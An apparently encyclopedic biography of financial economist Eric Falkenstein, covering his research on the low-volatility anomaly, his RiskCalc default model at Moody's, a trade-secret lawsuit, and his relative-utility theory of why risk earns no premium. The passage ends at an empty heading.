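# Eric Falkenstein: finance economist, credit risk modeler and author of Falkenblog

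## Who is Eric Falkenstein, and how did his career develop?

Eric Falkenstein (born 1965) is an American financial economist who has worked in banking, at the rating agency Moody's and in hedge funds. At Moody's he developed RiskCalc, a model that estimates how likely a private company is to default. He has also written two books arguing that investors generally earn nothing extra for taking risk, and a blog, Falkenblog, that was most active around 2010. The books' argument goes back to his 1994 doctoral dissertation, which reported that volatile American stocks had earned less than less volatile ones, other things equal. Finance researchers now call this pattern the low-volatility anomaly. It is an anomaly only relative to a particular theory of how markets reward risk, and most of Falkenstein's career is hard to understand without knowing that theory.

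### Risk and return in the standard theory

Volatility is how widely an asset's return swings around its average. Analysts usually measure it by the standard deviation of returns or by its square, the variance. Beta measures only how strongly an asset's return moves with the whole market. The market has a beta of 1, and a stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to gain 1.5% when the market gains 1% and lose 1.5% when the market loses 1%. A stock can be volatile and still have a low beta. For example, a small drug company's shares may jump or collapse on the result of one clinical trial, whatever the market does that day. Economists call this company-specific movement idiosyncratic volatility.

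The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) is a theory of which of these risks investors get paid for. William Sharpe, John Lintner and Jack Treynor each derived a version of it independently, as Jensen (1968) noted in setting out its assumptions. All investors dislike risk and look ahead over the same single period. They share the same expectations, and they choose portfolios only by expected return and variance. There are no taxes or trading costs, and investors can buy any fraction of any asset. Under those conditions everyone spreads their money widely, so that the idiosyncratic swings of different companies largely cancel out. What remains is the movement that all stocks share, and only that earns a reward:

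E[R] = Rf + beta × (E[Rm] − Rf)

Here E[R] is the expected return on the asset, Rf is the return on a safe asset such as a Treasury bill, and E[Rm] is the expected return on the market. The term in parentheses is the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from the stock market. Multiplying this premium by beta gives the asset's risk premium.

Suppose Treasury bills pay 3% and investors expect 8% from the market, so the equity premium is 5 points. A stock with a beta of 1.5 should return 3 + 1.5 × 5 = 10.5%, and a stock with a beta of 0.5 should return 5.5%. If the second stock earns 8% a year, the extra 2.5 points are its alpha, the return beyond what the model predicts. Jensen wanted to use alpha to judge fund managers, since a manager who merely buys high-beta stocks in a rising market has shown no skill. Falkenstein used the same tools to ask whether returns rise with beta at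 all.

### From St. Louis to Northwestern

The order of Falkenstein's jobs comes from the "About Me" page of Falkenblog, which gives the year of his doctorate but few other dates. At Washington University in St. Louis he was a teaching assistant to Hyman Minsky, the economist who argued that long periods of calm lead borrowers and banks to take on the debts that later cause a crisis. Falkenstein credits Minsky with making him want to be a macroeconomist and with interesting him in risk. He wrote his senior thesis under Laurence Meyer, later a member of the Federal Reserve Board. Right after college he worked at the bank First Interstate for Jerry Jordan, who later became president of a regional Federal Reserve bank. Falkenstein is the only source for these early years, and he doesn't say what he did at First Interstate.

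He then earned a doctorate in economics from Northwestern University in 1994. His dissertation was "Mutual Funds, Idiosyncratic Variance, and Asset Returns", and he reproduces its opening on his website, in the list *Papers by date*. He argued in the dissertation that over the previous 30 years, stocks on the New York and American exchanges with higher variance had lower expected returns, even after he allowed for company size and the ratio of share price to book value. He also argued that mutual funds strongly prefer stocks that are liquid, well known and highly volatile.

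The adjustment for size matters a good deal because small companies tend to be volatile, so ranking stocks by variance partly ranks them by size. *Stock Returns, Beta, Variance, and Size*, an earlier study of New York stocks from 1962 to 1980, found that the fifth of stocks with the highest variance had beaten the fifth with the lowest by 3.2% a year, but found no specific link between a stock's return and its beta. Small companies also earned high returns in those decades, which can make volatility appear to be rewarded. Falkenstein argued that size had been hiding the true relation, and that among companies of similar size, the more volatile ones have tended to earn less.

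He thought his two findings were connected. In *Papers by subject*, a second list on the same site, he offers the "simple suggestion" that volatile stocks have qualities investors like, and that this preference lowers their returns. Demand raises a stock's price, which reduces the return a buyer can expect. If people expect a share to be worth $110 in a year, a buyer who pays $100 can expect a 10% return. If demand raises the price to $105, the expected return falls below 5%. He could observe the preferences of one group of investors, mutual funds, directly.

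### What mutual funds bought

Falkenstein published the half about mutual funds in the *Journal of Finance* as *Preferences for Stock Characteristics as Revealed by Mutual Fund Portfolio Holdings* (1996). In it, he examined what American open-end funds owned in 1991 and 1992. Joseph Vu (1997) describes the method in a summary for the *CFA Digest*. Falkenstein took the holdings of more than 1,000 funds in each year from the research firm Morningstar. He calculated how much of each stock the funds held, both in total and by type of fund, and compared those holdings with the stocks' characteristics. Morningstar had not compiled the records in hindsight, so the sample included funds that later closed.

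The funds preferred stocks that traded easily and avoided those with low share prices. That fits their trading costs, because the gap between the buying and selling prices is a larger fraction of a low share price. The funds also tended to avoid obscure companies, which Falkenstein identified by counting articles in major newspapers and the months since a stock was listed on its exchange. A fund has to spend money to find such companies, and Vu adds that their risk may be hard to estimate.

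Managers also mostly avoided small firms, except in funds that specialised in them. One reason was a rule that stopped many "diversified" funds from owning more than 10% of a company's voting shares. For a $5 billion fund, a 10% stake in a $200 million company is $20 million, or 0.4% of the portfolio, which is hardly worth an analyst's time.

Holdings varied with volatility in the same way in every type of fund Falkenstein examined, though the relationship was not linear. Vu calls it a preference for high volatility. Falkenstein's own abstract describes it as an aversion to stocks with low idiosyncratic volatility, which is milder than the dissertation's phrase "highly volatile stocks."

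The correlation between ownership and volatility could also arise because institutional buying makes stocks more volatile. *Volatility and the Institutional Investor*, another 1996 study, found that volatility rose with institutional ownership after controlling for company size, and its evidence favoured this explanation. Two years of fund holdings also cannot show that the funds' preferences had depressed returns over the previous thirty years. Falkenstein's paper has lasted better as a description of what funds own. The EconPapers index counted 381 citations of it by March 2025, and other researchers have used it in work on herding, since funds with the same preferences will buy the same stocks without copying one another.

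### The half that stayed out

The *Journal of Finance* paper is about holdings, and its abstract doesn't include the finding on returns. Falkenstein says that finding never appeared in a journal under his name. In *History of Low Volatility Investing* (2015), he recalls that economists in the early 1990s had no theory in which volatile stocks earn less, so referees assumed that such a result must contain a technical mistake. One reviewer told him that if less volatile stocks really earned more, he had to show how they carried more risk, which was what he was denying. Another compared the claim to saying that the world was flat. He also showed his results to Robert Hodrick, a prominent finance professor then at Northwestern, who "couldn't have been more indifferent".

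Twelve years after the dissertation, Hodrick and three co-authors published the effect in a leading journal. Falkenstein says they "basically scooped" him. By his account, they got it accepted by including it in a more conventional paper about how stocks respond to changes in market volatility, and by then behavioural economics had made editors more willing to publish a pattern without a full theory to explain it.

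He had narrowed his own claim for the same reason. In the web essay *The Scope of the Empirical Failure*, he says he stressed idiosyncratic volatility in the dissertation because his readers would have thought it absurd to claim that total volatility lowers returns. The work still brought him no campus interviews or academic job offers.

This account rests on Falkenstein's memory of unpublished reviews, and rejected authors seldom think the referees were right. In his own history, he lists earlier papers that pointed the same way, including one by Richard McEnally from 1974 and one by Robert Haugen and James Heins from 1975, so results of this kind could get into print. His account is more plausible as a description of a barrier to unknown authors at the most prestigious journals. He points out that the 1992 paper that did most to undermine the CAPM had Eugene Fama's name on it.

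### Banking, Moody's and a fund on the side

After Northwestern he joined KeyCorp, a bank in Cleveland, as an economist. He built its system for value at risk (the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability over a set period) and then a method for dividing capital among the bank's businesses. Vu names KeyCorp as his employer in early 1997, one of the few outside confirmations for these years. In *Papers by date*, Falkenstein calls himself a risk manager there "circa 1999". By May 2000 he had moved to Moody's, which published his first report on RiskCalc that month.

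Falkenstein kept pursuing the ideas in his dissertation. In *The Scope of the Empirical Failure* he recalls that in his first job after graduate school he pitched low-volatility investing to an asset manager with several billion dollars. He offered one or two percentage points of extra return with less volatility, but the people in charge weren't interested. He concluded that professionals care less about return per unit of volatility than about how far they stray from the index their clients judge them by. A portfolio of low-volatility stocks will lag badly in some rising markets, and its manager can lose clients as a result, even with a good long-run record.

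So in 1996 he set up the Falken Fund, an ordinary American corporation, with $120,000 of family money. It held 30 stocks with below-average volatility, chosen because they had risen most over the previous 12 months, and he revised the list every 6 to 12 months. He reports a return of 16.0% from January 1997 through August 2002, 12.1 points better than the S&P 500. He doesn't label these figures as annual, though they make little sense otherwise. At 16.0% a year, the original $120,000 would have grown to roughly $278,000.

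This is weak evidence for his theory. The figures are his own, and they cover a single small portfolio over less than six years. He also combined low volatility with momentum, the tendency of stocks that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while, and the total doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. The 12.1 points are not an alpha in Jensen's sense, because he gives no beta for the fund. But if his account is accurate, the Falken Fund shows that he was investing on the idea about ten years before asset managers began to sell low-volatility funds. He looked for an outside backer but found none.

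### Hedge funds and the Telluride lawsuit

He closed the experiment when he got a job at the hedge fund Deephaven. According to Falkenblog, he worked there for "a couple years" on convertible bonds, pairs of related stocks, and long-short equity, which means buying some stocks while betting against others. He says he began using the volatility idea at hedge funds in 2003. According to *Intellectual Property In Hedge Fund Land* (Ilene, 2009), an interview by a writer at the site Phil's Stock World, he moved to Telluride Asset Management in Minneapolis as a portfolio manager in 2004 and resigned in September 2006.

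Falkenstein intended to start a fund. When Telluride asked about it, he tried to reassure them by saying it would share only common tools with his old job: factors such as profitability, volatility and accruals (the part of reported profit not yet received as cash), and mean-variance optimization, the textbook method for choosing portfolio weights that minimize variance for a given expected return. Some months later, Telluride sued him for breaching his confidentiality agreement, which covered "ideas" conceived during his employment as well as trade secrets, and used his answer as a main exhibit.

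By Falkenstein's account, the court decided that Telluride could not own those factors or the optimization in general, but could claim particular uses of them. These were to be defined after the firm's lawyers had searched his computers, and they went through ten years of his files. He objected that nobody could then tell which uses were off limits. For example, if he arrived with a rule that kept companies worth more than $500 million, and raised the cutoff to $600 million while at Telluride, it was unclear which cutoffs he could use after he left. Until this was settled, any backer risked a claim on the profits, so the suit kept him out of fund management without a judgment against him.

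The case ended in mid-2008. Falkenstein had added counterclaims, chiefly that Telluride had wrecked a business deal of his by knowingly making overbroad claims. The judge urged mediation, and the two sides settled within hours. Both withdrew their claims for good, but Falkenstein told Ilene that he had also paid an undisclosed sum for a perpetual licence to the disputed concepts. The title of Capitalmind's *Hedge Fund Manager wins trade secret case* (2008) therefore overstates the result. Ilene interviewed only Falkenstein, so Telluride's reasons are known mainly through its legal claims.

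As a result of the suit, he is also not allowed to discuss his results at Telluride, which he calls his "largest datapoint as a portfolio manager", so the evidence about him as an investor is incomplete. He blamed this restriction and the stigma of having been in litigation for another year without work.

In September 2009 he told Ilene that he had just taken a job with a local options market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell options and profits from the difference between the two prices. He didn't name the firm, but the description matches Walleye Trading, the next employer in his own summary, where he developed tactics for high-frequency trading. He was then a portfolio manager at Pine River Capital Management. He gives no dates or results for Pine River, and his own account is the only source for his work at either firm.

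The latest project Falkenstein lists on Falkenblog's "About Me" page is a suite of derivatives contracts on Ethereum. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Ethereum is a public network on which anyone can post a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, without a broker. He says he worked on the contracts "for some time" before publishing them.

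## What did he build as a risk modeler at KeyCorp and Moody's?

At KeyCorp, Falkenstein first built a system to measure the trading desk's value at risk (VaR), the loss it should rarely exceed. Suppose a desk holds a $100 million position whose daily return has a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and average roughly zero, the desk will lose more than 2.33 standard deviations, or about $2.3 million, on about one day in a hundred. That amount is its one-day 99% VaR. The desk should expect a worse loss on two or three trading days a year, and VaR doesn't measure how much worse.

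The combined VaR of two positions depends on how closely they move together. A second position of the same size and volatility would raise the total to $4.7 million if the two always moved together, but only to about $3.3 million if they moved independently. So a VaR system needs a way to price every security the bank holds, plus estimates of how volatile the underlying risks are and how closely they move together.

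In *Integrating Quantitative Risk-Management through Economic Risk Capital*, Falkenstein (1998) wanted banks to apply the same measure to assets they never meant to sell. The alternative was to forecast next year's earnings under a few scenarios, which can miss real losses. If a bank holds $100 million in 30-year bonds paying 6% and the market rate rises to 7%, it still collects $6 million next year, so its forecast earnings don't change. But the bonds are now worth only about $88 million, because they will pay less than the new market rate for 30 years. He also complained that a standard scenario, in which all interest rates move by two percentage points, left out cases where long-term and short-term rates converge. Such a convergence had recently reduced most banks' lending margins.

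### Dividing a bank's capital

His larger project at KeyCorp was economic capital. A bank's equity absorbs losses before its lenders suffer any, and economic capital is the amount of equity the bank needs for the risks it takes. In *Prioritize Risk Bucket Definition and Validation, Not PDFs*, Falkenstein (2000) described it as the amount consistent with the bank's target debt rating. Allocating it means charging each part of the bank for the share its risks use. By his count on Falkenblog, he did this for 5 major business lines, 23 secondary ones and 138 tertiary ones. The trade interview *RMO Q&A* confirms that he was KeyCorp's head of capital allocations.

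He illustrated the problem with two banks. Bank A has $10 billion in credit card loans and $5 billion in commercial property loans, and Bank B has the reverse. Both have $15 billion of loans, so nobody can tell which bank is riskier without deciding how much riskier one kind of lending is than the other. Falkenstein thought managers should express that judgement as a number, because otherwise each reader of the report would have to guess. A company can then simply divide its equity among its businesses in proportion to their risk. If it has $100 of equity and two businesses with risks of 15 and 25, the first gets $37.50 and the second $62.50.

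A bank can then judge its businesses by what they earn after the cost of their equity. Suppose equity costs 12% a year. A business that earns $25 million on $100 million of capital returns 25% and adds $13 million after that cost. Another that earns $5 million on $10 million returns 50% but adds only $3.8 million. Falkenstein preferred the dollar figure, called economic value added, because ranking by percentage return can favour the less valuable business. Kimball's *Economic Profit and Performance Measurement in Banking*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes banks' growing use of such measures.

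Economic capital also helps price loans, though Falkenstein warned against charging whatever rate produces a target return on equity. Doing so ignores how many customers will leave when the price goes up. A third use was what he called regulatory arbitrage. Regulators then required the same capital against every commercial loan, so a loan to a very safe company tied up more equity than its risk justified. A bank could gain by moving such loans off its balance sheet.

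Five years later he no longer believed part of this. Falkenstein (2003), in *Value-at-Risk and Capital Allocation*, compared 346 banks using data from 1980 to 2002. If markets demanded more capital for more risk, banks with more volatile earnings should have had more equity relative to their assets. He found no correlation between the two, and compared this to the lack of a link between risk and return among stocks. He now told risk managers to ask how much equity the market requires of similar businesses, for example by replacing a set of loans with corporate bonds that have similar default rates. He still considered VaR essential for anticipating bad outcomes.

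The comparison is weaker evidence against economic capital than he suggested. Regulation could produce the same result, because the rules he had criticised in 1998 set similar capital minimums for safe and risky lenders. Deposit insurance also gives depositors little reason to demand that a risky bank hold more capital.

### Why private firms are hard to rate

A bank needs each borrower's default probability, the estimated chance that the borrower fails to pay within a set period, to allocate capital to loans. If a $1 million loan has a 2% default probability and the bank would lose 40% of the money in a default, the expected loss is $8,000. By 1999 Falkenstein was telling bankers to get expected losses right before modeling the whole portfolio.

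For a large listed company, a lender can look up an agency's credit rating or estimate the risk from the share price, using a method that comes from the economist Robert Merton. Shareholders own whatever is left after a company pays its debts, and get nothing if the debts exceed the assets. Their shares are therefore a kind of option on the company's assets, and an analyst can infer the value and volatility of the assets from the price and volatility of the shares. If a company has assets of $100 million, with a yearly standard deviation of $10 million, and debts of $80 million, it is two standard deviations away from default. This method doesn't work for private firms because they have no share price.

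KMV, which sold default estimates of this kind, nevertheless wanted to keep the theory for private firms and estimate the missing pieces. *A Comment on Market vs Accounting Based Measures of Default Risk* gives KMV's reason, which is that a lender may need to know what happens if a borrower suddenly takes on much more debt. That calls for a model of what causes default, because correlations among ordinary firms may be a poor guide to an unusual one.

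Falkenstein doubted that the Merton model was good enough even for listed companies. In *Some Empirical Results on the Merton Model* (2001), he and Boral used 1,450 American defaults since 1980 to argue that other information, such as net income relative to assets, improves on its predictions. For private firms, he favoured learning directly from private firms that had defaulted. *Similarities and Differences between Public and Private Firm Risk* (2000), which he wrote at Moody's, compares how financial ratios relate to default in public and private firms. Most of the patterns are similar, but some differ in ways that would mislead a lender.

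Public companies with the highest share of debt falling due soon default much more often than others, but Falkenstein found no such relation among private firms. Most private firms borrow from banks, and capital rules encouraged banks to write what were really long-term loans as 364-day loans, so the official due date is a poor indicator of risk.

Fitting a model to the agencies' ratings doesn't solve the problem either. The quick ratio compares a company's cash and other easily sold assets with its short-term debts, and companies with higher quick ratios default less often. Yet highly rated companies tend to have low quick ratios, because they can borrow at short notice and don't need the cash. A model fitted to ratings would therefore wrongly count a high quick ratio as a sign of risk.

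### How RiskCalc works

Falkenstein, Andrew Boral and Lea Carty published the full method in May 2000 as *RiskCalc for Private Companies: Moody's Default Model*. Falkenstein regarded the data as the real advance. In *Building statistical models for middle-market credit risk* (2000), he noted that academic studies since 1968 had used an average of only 40 defaulting firms.

The reported size of Moody's sample varies. At the launch, American Banker's *Moody's Product to Calculate Default Risk* put it at 28,000 private firms and 1,600 defaults. *Similarities and Differences between Public and Private Firm Risk* reports over 30,000 companies, 156,000 financial statements and more than 1,500 defaulting firms. A month later, Falkenstein cited about 1,000 defaults in the United States and Canada and another 1,000 in Australia. Each of these default counts is at least 25 times the academic average.

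Falkenstein describes three steps: transform, model and map.

The first step turns each ratio into a default rate. For example, Moody's sorted firms by net income relative to assets, divided them into 50 groups, and counted how many in each group defaulted over the next five years. It then smoothed the results into a curve. The curve for net income falls steeply among the weakest earners and flattens among the stronger ones. Unlike a formula that gives every point of profit the same weight, it lowers the estimated risk a great deal when a firm moves from a loss to a modest profit, but hardly at all when a firm moves from a good profit to an excellent one.

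The second step combines the default rates from the separate curves in a probit regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(default) = Φ(a + b₁T₁ + b₂T₂ + … + bₙTₙ)

Each T is the default rate read from one ratio's curve, and the b's are the weights that best fit past defaults. The constant a sets the general level, and Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the total into a probability. Falkenstein began with one measure each of size, profitability, debt, liquidity and growth, and kept only inputs with positive and statistically significant weights. Because every T is already a default rate, a negative weight would mean a worse ratio made the firm safer, which is usually a fluke in the data.

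In the third step, Moody's checked the model's output against the default rates of past firms with similar scores, and used those rates. It then adjusted for the usual difference between the share of defaulters in a sample and the share among all private firms.

Here is an invented firm, with invented curves and weights. It has $5 million in assets and makes a small profit.

| Input | Firm's value | Five-year default rate at that value (T) | Weight (b) | b × T |
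|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $5 million | 5.0% | 2 | 0.100 |
| Liabilities / assets | 70% | 7.0% | 4 | 0.280 |
| Net income / assets | 1% | 6.0% | 5 | 0.300 |
| Quick ratio | 0.6 | 6.5% | 3 | 0.195 |
| Sales growth | 5% | 4.0% | 2 | 0.080 |

The last column adds up to 0.955. Adding the constant of −2.4 gives −1.445, which Φ converts to a probability of 7.4%. If 8% of past firms with about this score defaulted within five years, the estimate becomes 8%. If 5% of all firms in the sample defaulted, but Moody's believes the true rate among private firms is 6%, multiplying the estimate by 6/5 gives a final five-year default probability of 9.6%. If the firm had instead lost money, and its default rate on the profit curve had doubled to 12%, the probability from the second step would rise from 7.4% to 12.6%.

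### How well does it predict?

Moody's judged its models mainly by how well they ranked firms. The tester lists all firms from riskiest to safest and counts what share of the eventual defaulters appears in the riskiest 5%, 10%, 20% and so on. If the ranking is random, the riskiest 10% of firms will include about 10% of the defaulters. The accuracy ratio, also known as the Gini coefficient, summarises the results across all cutoffs. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100%. A score of 50% means the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor three times out of four.

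A model can do well on this test and still give the wrong probabilities, because doubling every estimate would leave the ranking, and so the score, unchanged. That's why RiskCalc also needs the mapping step.

The best-known rival was the Z-score, a weighted sum of five financial ratios that Edward Altman published in 1968. The original version includes the market value of the company's shares, so lenders need a modified one for private firms. Falkenstein reported that in Moody's tests, academic models of this kind had predicted default only about as well as a single ratio, such as liabilities to assets. Moody's had a competing product, and its rivals couldn't examine its database. Still, it is plausible that a formula estimated on a few dozen companies would do poorly on thousands of much smaller ones, and the median firm in Moody's private database had $2 million in assets.

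Accuracy ratios also depend on the sample, so a fair comparison requires every model to rate the same firms. Blochwitz, Liebig and Nyberg (2000) compared KMV's product with the German central bank's own model this way in *Benchmarking Deutsche Bundesbank’s Default Risk Model, the KMV Private Firm Model*. Even there, one of the three researchers worked for KMV.

Moody's own data had gaps too. Staff had added many of the defaults by hand, and people tend to remember and keep records of larger failures, so bigger firms appeared more likely to default. The modelers believed the opposite and adjusted for it, though Falkenstein acknowledged that the sample alone didn't justify the change. The adjustment was probably right, but it means RiskCalc rested partly on judgement.

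A more serious problem was that the private data came mainly from 1995 to 1999, when the American economy was growing steadily. A model fitted to good years may rank borrowers correctly in a recession but still predict far too few defaults. Adjusting its predictions to an assumed average default rate helps only if that average is close to the actual rate in the year ahead.

RiskCalc also leaves out much of what a loan officer knows. An experienced lender may believe that firms that have survived a recession are safer, but Falkenstein thought this would be very hard to prove statistically, so a benchmark had to leave it out. He suggested that lenders adjust the model's estimates where they saw reason to, record their changes, and check later whether these had improved the estimates.

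### Later versions

Moody's soon produced models for other countries. When it launched a British one, Carty said in *Moody's extends RiskCalc coverage to UK* that the model could help decide whether to make a loan, whether its interest rate is high enough, whether to keep it on the balance sheet and how much capital to assign to it. Falkenstein had worked on most of these questions at KeyCorp.

RiskCalc changed most after Moody's bought KMV in 2002. Version 3.1 added an adjustment for the credit cycle based on stock prices (Finextra, *Moody's KMV launches private company credit risk modelling tool in France*). *What's New with RiskCalc Plus and Private EDFs*, a Moody's presentation (Dwyer, 2011), says the adjustment is made by industry. If investors become gloomy about construction, for example, the estimated default risk of private builders can rise before their next annual accounts appear.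 The adjustment dealt with the weakness of the 1990s data by combining Falkenstein's approach with some of KMV's. Moody's later added defaults from the 2008 financial crisis to its American model, and by then RiskCalc had 28 versions for different countries and industries (BIIA, *Moody’s Analytics enhances RiskCalc Plus*).

Another weakness was that small firms usually lack reliable financial statements, as Moody's acknowledges in *Improve your Lending with Scores from RiskCalc Small Business* (2018). The product described there can estimate a firm's default probability without them, using records of how the firm has paid its loans and suppliers. By then Moody's database covered 19.5 million private firms and 3.1 million defaults.

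Moody's has also tested RiskCalc against machine learning. According to Best Practice AI's summary of the study, the newer methods raised the accuracy ratio by only 2 to 3 percentage points on the same data. Adding information on how borrowers used their credit lines and repaid their loans raised it by 8 to 10 points, whichever method Moody's used. The version of RiskCalc tested still transformed each input separately and then added the weighted results, much as Falkenstein had described in 2000. The study also supports his view that better data matters more than a cleverer formula.

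On Falkenblog he calls RiskCalc the world's leading default model for private firms, and Moody's KMV advertised "the most accurate models on the market". Both had an interest in saying so, and neither offered an independent comparison as evidence. Other researchers have returned to the approach he warned against. In *Monitoring Privately-held Firms’ Default Risk in Real Time*, Chan-Lau, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on about 35,000 listed companies and applied it to more than 4 million private ones. They added market-wide signs of distress and economic data to the firms' ratios so the estimates could change between annual accounts.

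## Why does he argue that risk earns no reward, and does the evidence agree?

Falkenstein made his full argument in two books. The first, *Finding Alpha: The Search for Alpha When Risk and Return Break Down* (Wiley, 2009), explains why he thinks the CAPM failed and what should replace it. The last third covers the practical search for alpha, including how quickly good strategies stop working. In a 2009 blog post, *My Book Finding Alpha*, he admitted that his wife and sister had found the book too difficult.

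The first book cost $95, which he thought too much for a wide readership, so in August 2012 he self-published the second, *The Missing Risk Premium: Why Low Volatility Investing Works*, for $14.95. It has about 160 pages, mostly theory and evidence, with one chapter on practical implications. In *my new book is out* (2012), he called it "priced for the masses, but not written for them". The book also let him bypass the academic journals that had turned him down. Between the two books he posted a long paper, *Risk and Return in General* (2010), which contains the mathematics.

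### Envy instead of greed

Standard theory assumes that people care about their own wealth, and that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Losing $10,000 therefore hurts more than gaining $10,000 helps, so people want a reward for any risk they can't diversify away. Falkenstein assumes instead that people care mainly about how their wealth compares with other people's, which economists call relative utility. He says in *Finding Alpha Videos* that people are "more envious than greedy".

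If Falkenstein is right, risk means departing from what everyone else holds. A person who owns no stocks falls behind their neighbours when the market rises, just as a person who borrows to buy extra stocks falls behind when it crashes. He calls the first cowardly and the second reckless, and thinks investors see both as equally bad.

He illustrates this with two stocks and two states of the world, which are equally likely here:

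| | Calm stock | Volatile stock | Average of the two | Calm stock against average | Volatile stock against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad state | 0% | −10% | −5% | +5 | −5 |
| Good state | 20% | 30% | 25% | −5 | +5 |

Both stocks return 10% on average. The volatile one has twice the range, but in each state both stocks miss the average of the two by 5 points. They are equally risky for an investor who cares only about returns relative to that average, so the volatile stock doesn't need to offer a higher return. An investor who splits the money evenly between them always matches the average and takes no relative risk.

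Falkenstein offers several reasons to believe people think this way. Incomes in Japan rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet people said they were about as happy as before. Professionals also tend to describe risk relative to a benchmark. When an interviewer asked Eugene Fama about the risk of small stocks, he said they had been "in a depression" in the 1980s. By Falkenstein's account, small stocks' total returns that decade were similar to those of the 1970s, and they had only lagged the large companies in the S&P 500.

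He also cites the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that the standard assumption has absurd consequences. Under that assumption, someone who always refuses a coin toss to lose $10 or gain $11 should also refuse one to lose $100 or gain any sum, however large. *Alternative Views on the Link between Risk Aversion and Diminishing Marginal Utility* (Menzl 2021) reviews both men's work. Rabin's result is a serious problem for the standard account of caution, but it doesn't show that envy should replace it.

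### From envy to a zero premium

In *Relative Utility*, the theoretical part of the 2010 paper, Falkenstein compares people who care only about their own wealth with people who care only about how it compares with other people's. The version below joins the two cases with a weight, g, which is an illustration and not part of his model.

Let b be an investor's exposure to the market, where 1 means holding the market and 0 means holding only safe assets. The equity premium is π, the market's volatility is σ, and a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The weight g is 0 for someone who ignores the benchmark and 1 for someone who cares only about it. The investor chooses b to maximize

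(b − g)π − (a/2)(b − g)²σ²

The first term is the expected gain over the benchmark, and the second is a penalty for variation around it. A little more exposure adds to the first at the rate π and raises the penalty at the rate a(b − g)σ². The best choice is where the two are equal:

b = g + π/(aσ²)

Investors together own the whole market, so their average exposure must be 1. Setting b to 1 gives

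π = (1 − g)aσ²

With a = 2 and σ = 20%, aσ² is 8%. The premium is 8% if investors ignore the benchmark, 4% if g is one half, and zero if they care only about the benchmark (g = 1). In that last case, if stocks offered a premium of 5%, every investor would want an exposure of 1 + 0.05/0.08, or about 1.6. They can't all own more than the market, so they would bid up prices until the premium was gone.

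Falkenstein also reaches this result without choosing a value for risk aversion. A stock with a beta of 0.5 and one with a beta of 1.5 deviate equally from the market. If that makes them equally risky, they must have the same expected return. Expected returns lie on a straight line when plotted against beta, so the line must be flat. finmathblog's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2013) works through the second book's two-person version and explains the intuition that investors don't mind a crash if their neighbours lose too.

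The derivation assumes that everyone has the same beliefs and the same dislike of risk, uses the same benchmark, looks one period ahead, and can borrow and lend at the safe rate. It also assumes that people care only about their wealth relative to that benchmark, which is the hardest assumption to accept. Falkenstein concedes in *Risk and Return in General* that people weigh both relative and absolute wealth. In his 2015 history of low-volatility investing, he says that explaining the anomaly takes both kinds of preference.

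But if people care at all about absolute wealth, g is below 1 and the premium is positive. At g = 0.75, it would be 2%. He criticised other economists' models for mixing the two motives, because a model that allows almost any premium is hard to refute, but given his concession, the same criticism applies to his own theory.

Relative utility alone also can't explain why the riskiest assets seem to earn less than safe ones, so he adds optimists to the model. Suppose the safe asset pays 3% and one of two investors, the optimist, expects a risky asset to return 7%. In his model, the market balances only when the other investor, the realist, expects it to return −1%. With the values of a and σ used above, the realist would still put 75% of their wealth in the risky asset, because holding none would mean falling far behind if the optimist turned out to be right.

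He gives several reasons why people might favour volatile stocks. Overconfident investors want to use their supposed skill where the gains are largest, and fund managers need a spectacular year to attract clients. Other investors enjoy a long shot. Limits on short selling (borrowing a stock and selling it, to profit if the price falls) make it harder for sceptics to push prices down.

### His evidence across assets

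Falkenstein accepts that nobody can test the general claim directly, since a defender can always say that the test measured the wrong kind of risk. So he looks across many markets, arguing that a real reward for risk should show up in most of them. The second book covers 25 asset classes. *The Scope of the Empirical Failure*, the survey in his 2010 paper, has most of the numbers.

For stocks, he formed groups of 100 American companies by beta and followed them from 1962 to July 2010, leaving out the smallest:

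| | Lowest beta | Beta near 0.5 | Beta near 1 | Beta near 1.5 | Highest beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta afterwards | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Average annual return | 11.4% | 11.7% | 13.0% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Compounded annual return | 9.7% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.6% |

With an equity premium of 5 points, the CAPM predicts that the highest-beta group will beat the lowest by about 6 points a year, but the actual gap was only one point.

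A long-term investor earns the compounded return, which falls as volatility rises. For example, a stock that gains 50% and then loses 50% has an average return of zero, but leaves the investor with 75 cents on the dollar. The 0.6% for the highest-beta stocks looks too low, though. The group's standard deviation was 34.3%, and his own rule of thumb, subtracting half the variance from the average return, would give about 6.5%. The average returns, which are roughly flat, are the better evidence here because the CAPM is a theory about average returns.

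He also reweighted the S&P 500 to minimize its volatility, using only the previous year's prices. From 1998 to July 2010, this portfolio earned a compounded 6.6% a year, compared with 1.3% for the index, and was about a quarter less volatile. That period included two severe crashes, which favoured low-volatility stocks.

Among companies with agency credit ratings, stock returns were fairly flat down to the weaker grades and then fell sharply, and the firms closest to default did worst. The evidence on risky bonds was less clear. Merrill Lynch's index of high-yield (junk) bonds returned 8.47% a year from 1987 to August 2010, against 7.51% for safer corporate bonds, but Falkenstein thought the index ignored the cost of trading bonds that seldom change hands. In funds that people could buy, junk bonds earned 5.65% and safer bonds 6.23%, though he had less than five years of data.

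The largest losses come from bets that resemble lottery tickets. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a stock at a fixed price, and it pays off only if the stock rises above that price. From 1996 to 2005, the one-month calls that needed the biggest rise to pay off lost 37% on average over the month. Bettors on horses at 100 to 1 got back about 14 cents per dollar, compared with about $1.03 for those who backed extreme favourites. State lottery players lose about 47% of their stake on average.

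Reading the Markets objected that an option buyer pays for the leverage, so losses on options don't show that stocks lack a premium. That is right about stocks, but the losses are still hard to reconcile with standard theory, in which call options should earn even more than the underlying stocks.

Lotteries are weaker evidence against the CAPM. A lottery ticket's payoff has nothing to do with the market, so its beta is zero and the CAPM predicts no extra return for its risk. But lotteries show that many people will pay for a small chance of a fortune, which supports Falkenstein's explanation of why volatile stocks do badly.

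### Why have stocks beaten cash?

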